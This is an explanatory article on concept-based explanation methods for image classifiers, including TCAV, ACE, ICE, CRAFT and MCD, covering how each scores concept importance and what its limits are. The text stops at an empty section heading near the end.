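# Concept-based explanations for image classifiers: how concepts are scored for importance and what limits their use

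## What is a concept-based explanation of an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "zebra", "cab" or "police van". Most classifiers today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training. Nobody can tell from those numbers why a photograph was put in one class rather than another. A concept-based explanation tries to answer that question using concepts people recognise. It might state how much the class "zebra" depends on stripes, or how much "police van" depends on wheels. The answer is not always reassuring. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) found in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" in a widely used network.

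### From pixels to logits

A colour photograph reaches the network as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). At the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, that makes 150,528 numbers. The network passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and usually applies a simple function to the results, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights in those sums.

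Researchers developed most concept-based methods for convolutional networks, in which a layer applies the same small set of weights at every position of the image. The layer's output is a coarse grid that roughly preserves the image's spatial layout, with a list of numbers at each position. For example, the bird classifiers in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) turn a 224 by 224 image into a 7 by 7 grid with 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each position. The image's activation at that layer is the whole grid written as one list, which has 25,088 numbers when there are 512 at each position.

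Early layers of the network respond to simple features such as edges, and later layers combine these into parts and objects. Kim and colleagues checked this by training a simple classifier on each layer's activations to recognise a given concept. Accuracy for colours was high throughout the network, while accuracy for objects rose towards the later layers.

The final layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 for "zebra", "horse" and "cab" become probabilities of about 87, 12 and 2 per cent. Explanations usually use the logit because the probability of "zebra" changes even when only the logit for "horse" has changed.

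Kim and colleagues' notation is convenient for all of this. Let $x$ be an image made of $n$ numbers, and pick some layer $l$ that produces $m$ numbers. The function $f_l : \mathbb{R}^n \to \mathbb{R}^m$ maps the image to its activation at layer $l$. The function $h_{l,k} : \mathbb{R}^m \to \mathbb{R}$ maps that activation to the logit of class $k$. The logit for the image, $h_k(x)$, is then

$$h_k(x) = h_{l,k}(f_l(x)).$$

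The notation splits the network in two at layer $l$. A method can look for information about stripes in $f_l(x)$, the output of the first half, and then use $h_{l,k}$, the second half, to determine how that information affects the "zebra" logit.

The gradient of a function of many numbers lists how fast the output changes as each input changes while the others stay fixed. If the entry for one pixel is 0.5, then raising that pixel's value by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.005, though this approximation holds only for small changes. One backward pass from the logit towards the input computes the gradient efficiently, and the pass can stop at any layer. Continuing to the pixels gives the gradient of $h_k$ with respect to the image, while stopping at layer $l$ gives the gradient of $h_{l,k}$ with respect to the activation, which is needed to compute concept scores.

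### Saliency maps

The pixel gradient already gives a kind of explanation. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used it to draw what they called a saliency map. They ran the image through the network, computed the gradient of the class's logit with respect to every pixel, and drew the size of each entry as brightness. A small change to a bright pixel would alter the logit a lot.

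Maps made this way tend to be noisy. A popular successor, Grad-CAM, works on the coarse grid of a late layer instead. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all grid positions to get one weight for each number in the stack, computes the weighted sum of the stack at each position, and keeps only the positive results. Enlarging these results to the size of the photograph gives a smooth heatmap of the regions that raise the logit.

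If the heatmap for a zebra photograph is bright over the animal's flank, the logit depends on those pixels. But the flank's stripes, strong black-and-white contrast, hairy surface and curved outline all occupy the same pixels, so the map doesn't show which of them matter. Kim and colleagues also object that a map covers only one picture, so anyone who wants a conclusion about the whole class has to look through many maps and form an impression. If the ears are brighter in one cat's map than in another's, for example, it is unclear how important ears are for "cat". They add that users cannot ask about a concept of their own choosing. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, makes the related point that heatmaps give no insight into how the network encodes anything internally.

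A saliency map is meant to show which parts of an image mattered to a classifier, not what concept those parts represent. An experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that people can't reliably tell from the map even which parts mattered. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written into it. For some networks the caption always named the right class, and for others it had a fixed chance of being replaced by a random word. The researchers then tested the networks on pictures without captions to estimate whether each network relied on the picture or the caption. They showed saliency maps to 50 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and asked them to rate how important the picture and the caption had been to the network. Their answers were right 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50.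 They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

The picture and caption mostly occupy different parts of the image, so this was largely a question of location, which saliency maps should be good at showing. However, the test covered only two kinds of saliency map and two noise levels in an artificial setting, and its designers were proposing a rival method. It shows that people can misread these maps badly, but not that they always do.

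In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) still cite the weak link between important pixels and meaningful concepts as their reason for drawing a separate saliency map for each concept.

### What counts as a concept

Researchers don't agree on how to define a concept. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, say that a precise definition "is not easy" and list desirable properties instead. Examples of a concept should mean something to people and resemble one another more than they resemble examples of other concepts, and the concept should matter for the prediction. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, quote a definition that requires a concept to be important for the model's decision, but by default they use a looser one, in which a concept is a notion that natural language can describe.

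A concept, in the broad sense, is something that several images share and that an explanation treats as a single unit. This definition leaves out importance because importance is what one wants to measure. If stripes counted as a concept only when the network used them, no concept could turn out to be irrelevant. The definition also doesn't require a description in words, since some methods find their concepts automatically and a person tries to name them only afterwards.

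An input-space concept is defined by images or pieces of images. Kim and colleagues give the example of "curly", which can be defined by a set of hairstyle and texture pictures. Other concepts are defined by a word or by a label, such as a table column that records whether each bird has brown wings.

A semantic concept is one that people can name and agree on, such as a wheel. Ghorbani and colleagues include a test for this in their first property: different people should attach similar meanings to the concept's examples.

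A non-semantic pattern is a visual regularity that a network can use but that has no stable meaning for people. For example, Kim and colleagues took what was essentially random noise and changed it by one small gradient step towards "zebra". The network then classified the noise as a zebra, although no person could say what in the pixels had raised the logit.

Whether a concept is input-space is separate from whether it is semantic. Thirty photographs of striped things define an input-space concept that is also semantic. A patch containing some road and half a bumper also comes from an image, but people may well disagree about what it stands for.

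A texture can be a semantic concept, since any English speaker knows what "striped" means. Schwalbe lists texture (with "striped" as the example), colour and material among the types of semantic concept, along with whole objects and their parts. A method that finds only textures can therefore still find semantic concepts, though it may well miss a lot.

Researchers obtain input-space concepts in three main ways. A person can collect images that show the concept, as in Kim and colleagues' method TCAV. An algorithm can cut patches, called segments, out of the images of a class and group the similar ones, as in Ghorbani and colleagues' method ACE. Or a network can store patches of its training images as prototypes and compare parts of each new image with them, as in ProtoPNet, the bird classifier from *This Looks Like That*. A person chooses the concept only in the first approach. In ACE an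 algorithm picks out the concepts, and in ProtoPNet they come from training. In both cases, people have to work out afterwards what the patches have in common.

### The criticism by Sinha and Zhang

Some of the literature is critical of concepts defined in the input space. In *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, Sinha and Zhang (2025) dismiss them in one sentence of the introduction. They write that early research designed architectures that score the importance of such concepts and use them while predicting, but that these models can capture only "visually grounded, non-semantic concepts" and also "suffer from sampling bias in the training". The survey then focuses on models that learn concepts in their internal representations.

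Sinha and Zhang name two works from 2019 as examples, and neither fits the description well. The first, ACE, explains an already trained network, and its concepts play no part in the prediction. The survey cites the second as "Chen et al.", which a reader could easily take for ProtoPNet, but the reference list gives a paper by a different Chen, *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2018), which came out at a conference in 2019. An earlier paper from the same group, *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning* (Sinha, Xiong and Zhang, 2024), has the same reference, so the survey's entry is unlikely to be a mistake.

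That second work also explains a network after training. Its first author, Runjin Chen, and her co-authors train a second network, the explainer, to rebuild the classifier's score $\hat{y}$ as a sum of contributions from concepts:

$$\hat{y} \approx \alpha_1 y_1 + \alpha_2 y_2 + \dots + \alpha_n y_n + b.$$

Here $y_i$ measures how strongly concept $i$ shows up in the image, $\alpha_i$ is a weight that the explainer computes separately for each image, and $b$ is a constant. In one experiment, the concepts were parts of animals, such as eyes, ears, torso and legs. In another, the explainer used 39 facial attributes, such as a goatee, to explain the score for another attribute, such as "young". People can easily name all of these, so "non-semantic" is an odd word for them. The bias that Runjin Chen and colleagues discuss is the explainer's tendency, unless corrected, to rebuild the score from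 very few concepts and ignore the rest. This comes from how the sum is fitted, so it differs from sampling bias, which occurs when the chosen images don't represent what they are supposed to.

ProtoPNet matches the description much better than either work the survey cites, because it scores pieces of images and uses those scores to classify. The survey never cites ProtoPNet, but any fair test of the criticism has to include it.

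Sinha and Zhang give no experiment or source that supports their sentence, and they don't define "non-semantic". Later in the survey, they contrast "visually identifiable grounded concepts", such as colour, with "more semantic" ones, such as shape. If they mean "non-semantic" in that sense, they are claiming that these methods capture surface appearance and miss shape, which is a weaker claim than that the methods capture meaningless patterns. The stronger claim has some support, because Ghorbani and colleagues concede that their segmentation step sometimes returns meaningless patches, though they added a step to filter these out.

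"Sampling bias in the training" is also ambiguous. It could refer to the images that trained the classifier or to the images from which a method learns its concepts. An explanation that reveals skew in the classifier's training images is working as intended, but skew in the concept images makes the explanation itself wrong. One can check for skewed concept images by replacing them and leaving the classifier unchanged, since any change in the score must then come from the choice of images.

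## How does TCAV score a concept that a person has chosen?

Kim and colleagues designed TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) so that a user can pick any concept they can find pictures of and measure how a class's logit responds to it. The network needs no retraining, and the concept doesn't have to be one of its classes or appear in its training data. TCAV gives each combination of concept, class and layer a score between 0 and 1.

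### Turning images into a direction

Suppose a user wants to know whether a classifier's "zebra" prediction depends on stripes. The user collects concept images, here of striped things, and comparison images, usually random photographs. A small collection can be enough. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for the explanation software library Captum, uses 120 striped textures and several sets of 120 random photographs.

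The user runs both sets through the first part of the network, $f_l$, and records each image's activation at layer $l$. Each activation is a list of $m$ numbers, so it is a point in $m$-dimensional space. If the layer carries information about stripes, the points for striped images should lie mostly in a different region from the points for random images.

A separate linear classifier then learns to distinguish the two groups, while the network under study stays unchanged. The classifier multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and labels the image "striped" if the total is positive. The boundary between "striped" and "not striped" is therefore flat. It is a line if the activation has two numbers, a plane if it has three, and a hyperplane if it has more. The weights form a vector at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped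 side. Scaling that vector to length 1 gives the concept activation vector, or CAV.

For example, if a layer has only two numbers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, a linear classifier might label an image "striped" when $3a_1 + 4a_2 > 5$. The weights are (3, 4), a vector of length 5, so the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). Adding a little of this vector to any activation moves it straight towards the striped side.

The CAV depends on the concept images, the comparison images and how the user fits it. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) lists several ways to fit it, such as subtracting the average activation of the comparison images from that of the concept images.

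### Does the direction match the concept?

A linear classifier returns a direction for any two sets of images, so a user needs evidence that the "striped" CAV has to do with stripes. One check is to test whether the classifier recognises striped images outside its training set. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, point out that this accuracy shows only whether the layer encodes the concept. The network might encode stripes without using them to recognise zebras, so TCAV needs the further steps below.

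Kim and colleagues also sorted new pictures by how closely their activations pointed in the same direction as a CAV. They trained a CAV on photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, presumably because executives wear pinstriped suits and ties. When they sorted pictures of neckties by a "model women" CAV, the top three showed women wearing neckties. The CAVs clearly carry information about their concept images, but they can also reflect whatever else those images have in common, including clothes.

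In another check, the researchers started from a random image and repeatedly altered it to move its activation in the direction of the CAV. They judged by eye that the resulting patterns for "knitted texture" and two breeds of dog looked like the intended concepts.

### Turning the direction into a score

The next step is to measure how the "zebra" logit changes when a zebra image's activation moves along the CAV. For an image $x$, a concept $C$ with the CAV $v_C^l$, and a class $k$, the concept sensitivity is

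$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l.$$

The fraction is the change in the logit when the activation moves a distance $\epsilon$ along the CAV, divided by $\epsilon$. The expression on the right gives the same answer without moving the activation. It is the dot product of the CAV and the gradient of the logit with respect to the activation, calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the products. A positive sensitivity means that a small move towards "striped" would raise the "zebra" logit.

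The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which the sensitivity is positive. If class $k$ has $N_k$ images, and $N_k^+$ of them have a positive sensitivity, then

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{N_k^+}{N_k}.$$

Here is the calculation for four zebra images, using the CAV (0.6, 0.8):

| Zebra image | Gradient of the "zebra" logit | Dot product with the CAV | Concept sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
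| A | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 | 1.0 |
| B | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.12 + 0.08 | 0.2 |
| C | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.3 + 0.4 | 0.1 |
| D | (0.4, −0.6) | 0.24 − 0.48 | −0.24 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. This means only that a small step towards "striped" raises the logit for three quarters of the zebras, not that stripes account for 75 per cent of the decision. Wenkmann and Garreau read a score near 1 as a sign that the concept pushes images towards the class, a score near 0 as a sign that it pushes them away, and a score near 0.5 as no consistent effect.

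The score counts only the sign of each sensitivity, so images A and C each count once even though A's sensitivity is ten times C's. Dividing every gradient by a thousand would leave the score at 0.75. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that one could also use the size of the sensitivities, and later methods do. As Schnoor and colleagues stress, counting signs also makes the score fragile when sensitivities are close to zero, because a slightly different CAV can then flip many of the signs.

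The choice of layer can make the score even cruder. If only a linear layer lies between layer $l$ and the logits, the gradient is the same for every image, so all the sensitivities are equal and the score can only be 0 or 1.

Captum's worked example uses GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet. The tutorial computes the "striped" score for 50 zebra photographs at three layers, using two sets of random images. Every score is 0.98 or 1, so at most one photograph in each run had a sensitivity that wasn't positive.

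### Testing for significance

A single high score is weak evidence that a concept matters to the classifier. Kim and colleagues warn that even a randomly chosen set of "concept" images produces a CAV, which can get a high score by luck. They therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, with the same concept images but a different set of random images each time. A meaningful concept should get similar scores across the runs.

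They then apply a two-sided t-test, which compares how far the average score is from 0.5 with how much the scores vary between runs. If the distance is too large to be explained by chance, they treat the concept as related to the class. The test is two-sided, so averages well below 0.5 count too, since a concept may lower a logit. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which allows for testing more than one hypothesis by dividing the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. They set this number at two, so a threshold of 0.05 would become a stricter 0.025.

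Comparing a score with 0.5 makes sense because random CAVs score 0.5 on average. A random CAV is trained to separate one set of random photographs from another. Swapping the two sets reverses the CAV, which changes the sign of every sensitivity and turns a score of 0.9 into 0.1 (as long as no sensitivity is exactly zero). Both orders are equally likely, so the scores balance out over many runs, although any single score may be far from 0.5.

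The test caught errors, such as the high score that "dotted" received for "zebra" at one layer of GoogLeNet. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept for zebras.

However, a concept can pass the test without mattering much. If the scores from 500 runs had an average of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the average would be more than three standard errors from 0.5 and would pass easily. The test also can't reveal a problem with the concept images, because every run uses the same ones. If all the striped pictures happened to show animals, all 500 CAVs could share that flaw, and the scores might still be very consistent.

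Later work has departed from the original procedure. *E-TCAV* (2026), which proposes a faster version, uses 30 CAVs per concept and a threshold of 0.05. Captum compares the concept's scores with those of random concepts instead of with 0.5, and *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes the test the same way. "Statistically significant" can therefore mean somewhat different things in different papers.

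### Relative TCAV

Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have CAVs that point in similar directions, because both sets of images show hair and so differ from random photographs in much the same way. A user who cares about the colour can use relative TCAV, which trains the linear classifier to separate brown-hair images from black-hair images. The resulting CAV points from black hair towards brown and largely leaves out what the two sets share.

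When there are more than two concepts, the user contrasts each one with all the others combined. To score stripes for zebras, for example, Kim and colleagues suggest comparing striped images with a mixture of dotted and meshed images. Many of their published scores are relative in this sense.

A relative score has a narrower use than an ordinary one. Yeh and colleagues note that it helps to find the most relevant of several concepts, but not to decide whether a concept is relevant at all. This is because reversing a CAV between two concepts turns a score of $s$ into $1 - s$, so if one concept scores 0.3, the other scores 0.7. One of them will look fairly important even if the class depends on neither.

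### The caption experiment

Checking whether TCAV scores are right requires a network whose reliance on a concept is known. Kim and colleagues used four networks trained on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained each network with a different chance that a random word would replace the caption.

Even when the captions are perfectly reliable, a network can learn from the picture, the caption or both. The researchers therefore used each network's accuracy on pictures without captions as an approximate measure of how much it relied on the picture, with higher accuracy indicating more reliance.

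The researchers then computed TCAV scores for two concepts per class. For the picture concept, they used ordinary images of the class. For the caption concept, they kept the caption and shuffled all the other pixels, so that only the word was recognisable.

The scores closely followed the approximate truth for cabs and cucumbers, the classes for which the paper reports the comparison. All four networks recognised cabs well without captions, and the score for the cab picture was high in all four. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the score for the cucumber picture rose as the captions became less reliable.

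A later version of the experiment was less favourable to TCAV. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, used the same three classes but replaced the captions with letters in coloured squares, placed at random positions. They trained five networks, and the share of training images with letters ranged from none to all. To see what each network relied on, they tested it on images with the wrong letters, such as zebras marked "C" for cucumber. TCAV gave sensible scores for the network trained without letters. For the other four, it gave high scores to both the object and the letter, even where the fall in accuracy showed that one mattered much more than the other.

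De Santis and colleagues plausibly blame the sign count. If nearly every image has a positive sensitivity to both concepts, both scores will be near 1, however unequal the sensitivities are. The researchers were promoting a rival score that uses magnitudes, but the weakness follows from TCAV's formula. TCAV seems better at detecting that a network uses a concept than at ranking two concepts the network uses.

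### What people learned from the explanations

The 50 people who judged saliency maps for the caption networks did barely better than chance. Each person completed six tasks about a single network, one for each combination of three classes and two kinds of map. In each task, they saw four images with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were on a ten-point scale. In more than half of the conditions, the two ratings did not differ significantly or favoured the wrong concept. The two kinds of map never both led people to the right answer in the same case.

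This is evidence against those saliency maps, but it isn't evidence that people do better with TCAV. Yeh and colleagues write that participants given TCAV scores were almost always right, but Kim and colleagues compared the scores with the approximate truth themselves and describe no condition in which participants saw them.

De Santis and colleagues ran a similar comparison with the language model GPT-5 as the judge. It picked the more important concept 72 per cent of the time from Grad-CAM maps, 66 per cent from another kind of saliency map, and 98 per cent from their own method's output. That output included a separate importance figure for each of the two concepts, which made the task easy.

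In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs to rely on an irrelevant text tag, stripe pattern or blurred background. TCAV exposed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it performed poorly on the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only the legitimate concepts, the scores for a faulty network were not significantly different from those for a sound one.

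A study with 200 participants showed the same limit. Participants rejected the faulty network only if they had TCAV scores and knew in advance which irrelevant signals to look for. TCAV is useful for testing whether a network relies on a signal that someone already suspects.

### Scores for ImageNet networks

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used networks trained on ImageNet. Some scores matched common sense. Red was important for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. The score for stripes was already high in fairly early layers.

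Using 30 pictures per concept, TCAV gave "arms" a higher score for the "dumbbell" class than the other concepts tested. Earlier work had suggested this only visually. When researchers generated an image to produce a strong response to "dumbbell", it showed an arm holding the dumbbell.

The TCAV paper also reports that a race concept was important for the ping-pong ball class and that its influence grew towards the final layer, which agreed with earlier qualitative work. Nobody had labelled the training images by race or gender, so a user could not have found these dependencies by reading the list of classes.

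No one knew the correct answer for these networks, so agreement with expectations is weaker evidence than the caption experiment. Correlated concepts are a particular worry. Yeh and colleagues imagine a classifier that responds only to an animal's colour, and a dataset in which 90 per cent of the cats are white and 90 per cent of the dogs are black. The CAV for "cat" will then point in nearly the same direction as the CAV for "white", and TCAV may report that the output depends on "cat". Similarly, a high score for "female" might partly reflect long hair in the concept images. The score measures an association between a direction and a logit, and showing that the concept itself causes the change takes further work.

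### Grading diabetic retinopathy

The most practical test in the original paper concerned diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Doctors grade it from photographs of the retina on a scale from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe), using signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) or scars from laser treatment. Kim and colleagues treated these signs as concepts and scored their importance to a network that predicts the grade.

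At level 4, signs that doctors associate with that level scored high, and a sign that is irrelevant to it scored low. At level 1, microaneurysms scored high, as they should, but so did a broader category of aneurysms and haemorrhages that is more typical of level 2. This may explain a known error, in which the network often graded level 1 images as level 2. The doctor who advised the researchers said she would like to tell the network to put less weight on that category at level 1. The researchers didn't test whether changing the network would remove the error.

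In *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, Storås and Sundgaard (2024) repeated the exercise on a newer network. They used 45 concept images for each of six signs and 20 different sets of 45 comparison images. Retinal signs tend to occur together, so they kept the other five signs about equally common in the concept and comparison images. Microaneurysms ranked highest at level 1, and the growth of new blood vessels, which occurs only at level 4, ranked highest there.

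At level 2, the top concept was a type of abnormal small vessel that doctors associate mainly with level 3. Storås and Sundgaard checked the data and found such vessels in several level 2 images, so the score may have reflected a real pattern. It is hard to be sure, because an odd score could come from the network, the concept images or the labels, and agreement with medical guidelines can't establish which signs the network uses.

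In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) got around this problem in skin images by training 16 classifiers to detect one known sign each, such as visible blood vessels, instead of the skin cancer itself. They paired training images that differed in the target sign but were similar in six others. TCAV passed the test for a classifier if, in at least six of eight settings, it scored the target sign highest and that score differed significantly from the scores for random CAVs. It passed for 11 of the 12 convolutional networks and for none of the four vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

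Rahman and colleagues also trained a classifier on randomly shuffled melanoma labels, so it had nothing real to learn. Its strongest TCAV effect was still 83 per cent as large as the median for the genuine melanoma classifiers. The shuffled-label classifier's logits barely varied from one image to the next, but the TCAV score does not reflect this because it counts only signs.

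## How are concepts cut out of images and scored automatically?

TCAV can only score concepts that somebody thinks of testing. The list of possible concepts is endless, each one needs its own set of example images, and people may not think of the right ones. To remove this dependence on people's choices, Ghorbani and colleagues developed ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), which extracts candidate concepts from images of the class and then scores them with TCAV.

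They require a concept to be meaningful (its examples make sense to people), coherent (its examples resemble one another) and important (its presence is necessary for correctly predicting the class). A TCAV score can't show that a concept is necessary, so they also ran a removal test.

### The steps of ACE

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception-V3 for 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. For each class, they started with 50 training images.

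ACE cuts up the images with SLIC, a fast algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into compact segments. It segments each image three times, aiming for 15, 50 and 80 segments, so one class yields about 7,250 segments. Large segments may contain whole objects, while small ones mostly show parts, textures or colours. Neural networks trained for segmentation would give cleaner pieces, but they are slower and most can't vary the resolution.

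Inception-V3 needs inputs of a fixed size, so ACE resizes each segment to that size regardless of its shape and fills the empty area with grey. The network computes the segment's activation at a late layer, mixed_8. ACE treats two segments as similar if the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between their activations is small. The researchers chose mixed_8 as the best compromise between matching textures and matching objects.

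Next, k-means clustering sorts the segments into 25 groups. The algorithm starts with 25 provisional centres, assigns every segment to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its segments, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

To remove outliers, ACE keeps only the 40 segments closest to each centre. It also deletes entire clusters that are too rare. A cluster survives if it meets one of these conditions:

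- Its segments come from more than half of the images.
- Its segments come from more than a quarter of the images, and it has more segments than there are images.
- It has more than twice as many segments as there are images.

The last two conditions must refer to a cluster's size before trimming, since a cluster trimmed to 40 segments could not outnumber 50 images. The filter is meant for cases such as a lawn in a single photograph of a police van. The lawn may produce many similar segments, but it has little to do with the class.

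Finally, each surviving cluster serves as a set of concept images for TCAV and receives a score.

### What ACE found

Many results were unsurprising. The lettering on a police van mattered for classifying it, for example, while the asphalt under it did not. For carousels, the lights mattered more than the seats. The most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found jerseys in 48 of the 50 basketball training images they inspected, so the network had probably learned a real pattern in its training data. Someone choosing concepts by hand could easily have missed the jerseys.

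For the removal test, the researchers took 1,000 validation images from the same 100 classes, segmented them, and assigned each segment to the concept whose examples it most resembled. They then removed the concepts in order of importance. Removing the top five made the network misclassify more than 80 per cent of the images it had previously classified correctly. They also tried adding concepts instead, and the top five were enough to reach about 80 per cent of the original accuracy.

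This is good evidence that the top concepts cover regions the network needs, but weaker evidence that the ranking is right, because removing a concept that fills half the image will lower accuracy whatever the concept is. When comparing methods in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023) therefore plotted accuracy against the share of pixels removed.

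Ghorbani and colleagues also noticed that ACE can return near-duplicate concepts. In one case it returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three concepts with similarly high scores. They couldn't tell whether the network distinguishes these surfaces or whether the clustering had split a single concept. Some clusters had no clear common theme, but none of these ranked among the top five for any of the 100 classes.

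### Factorisation instead of clustering

ACE assigns each segment to one cluster or to none, and discards whatever doesn't fit. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) object in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* that the information lost this way can't be measured, because the network's prediction can't be reconstructed from the clusters. Their method, ICE, replaces clustering with matrix factorisation.

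ICE doesn't cut up the image. It takes the grid of activations at a late layer and treats the list of numbers at each grid position as a description of that part of the image. Fifty images with a 7 by 7 grid give 2,450 such lists, which become the rows of a matrix $V$. ICE then looks for two smaller matrices whose product is close to $V$:

$$V = SP + U.$$

Each row of $P$ is a concept direction, $S$ contains the strength of each concept at each position, and $U$ is the error. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) makes this error as small as it can without using negative numbers in $S$ or $P$. This restriction suits networks that replace negative activations with zero, and it lets concepts add to one another but not cancel out.

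Here is an example with four positions, three numbers per position and two concepts:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\4&2&0\\0&1&3\\2&2&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the first concept is "eye" and the second is "mouth". The first position shows an eye, the second shows an eye twice as strongly, the third shows a mouth, and the fourth shows both. The error in this example is zero, which almost never happens with real activations. K-means would have to put the fourth position in a single cluster.

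Because $SP$ has the same form as the original activations, a user can feed it through the rest of the network and see how much the prediction changes. The calculation is simple if the remaining layers only average the positions and apply the class's weights. With weights of (1, 0, 2), one unit of "eye" adds 2 to the logit and one unit of "mouth" adds 6. Their average strengths are 1 and 0.5, so the concepts contribute 2 and 3. These add up to 5, the same value the original activations give before the network adds its constant.

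Zhang and colleagues compared NMF with k-means and principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, and it allows negative values. PCA reproduced the network's predictions best, NMF came close, and k-means did worst. The researchers also asked 157 people to match a highlighted image region to one of five concepts. For ResNet50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, participants were right 74 per cent of the time with NMF, 66 per cent with k-means and 38 per cent with PCA. NMF was significantly better than PCA in all three of their experiments, but significantly better than k-means in only one. The k-means version clustered grid positions instead of segments, so this was not a direct test of ACE.

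*CRAFT*, by Fel, Picard and colleagues, applies NMF to random square crops of the images, enlarged to the input size. Crops need no grey filling, and many networks see similar crops during training. CRAFT averages each crop's activation over the grid positions before factorising, so a concept doesn't depend on where in the crop it appears. ICE uses the same concept directions at every position, so Fel and colleagues seem mistaken when they say that it treats grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts.

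CRAFT can also split a concept that people find hard to understand. It takes the 10 per cent of crops that express the concept most strongly and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have merged different things. Fel and colleagues showed people a crop and asked whether it fitted better with the original group or with the narrower one. Both experts and laypeople chose the narrower group about 75 per cent of the time.

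An example from CRAFT shows what such concepts can add to a heatmap. A network had classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". CRAFT traced the error mainly to two concepts, which the researchers interpreted as dirt and ski pants. Both are common in pictures of people shovelling.

### Concepts with several dimensions

In ICE and CRAFT, each concept is a single direction. Vielhaben and colleagues argue that one direction may be too narrow, and their method MCD lets a concept be a subspace, such as a plane, that contains many directions. MCD approximates the activation at each grid position from a few other activations, then groups positions whose activations can be approximated from one another. PCA then finds the main directions within each group. Anything outside these subspaces goes into a remainder.

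If only averaging and a linear layer follow, the contributions of the concepts and the remainder add up exactly to the logit, apart from a constant. MCD also measures how much of the class's weight vector $w$ the concepts cover:

$$\eta = 1 - \frac{\lVert w^{\perp}\rVert^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2},$$

where $w^{\perp}$ is the part of $w$ that lies in the remainder. If $w$ has length 5 and $w^{\perp}$ has length 3, this completeness score is 1 − 9/25, or 0.64. For "police van", the researchers kept adding concepts until the score reached 0.5. They interpreted the resulting five concepts as windows and livery, livery alone, blue lights, buildings and tyres. The arithmetic is exact, but the names are still guesses based on example images.

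### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large "dictionary". Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, show that k-means, PCA, NMF and sparse autoencoders all solve the same factorisation problem under different restrictions. In their tests on four large vision models, sparse autoencoders rebuilt activations more accurately than older methods that used equally few directions. However, retraining one with a different random seed gave a quite different dictionary. For one model, the average similarity between matched directions was only about 0.5 (identical dictionaries would score 1). Fel, Lubana and colleagues proposed a variant that seemed much more stable, but Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found that its runs had all started from the same dictionary. When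 they used random starting points on a language model, the variant's dictionaries differed more between runs than those of an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

### Cutting better pieces

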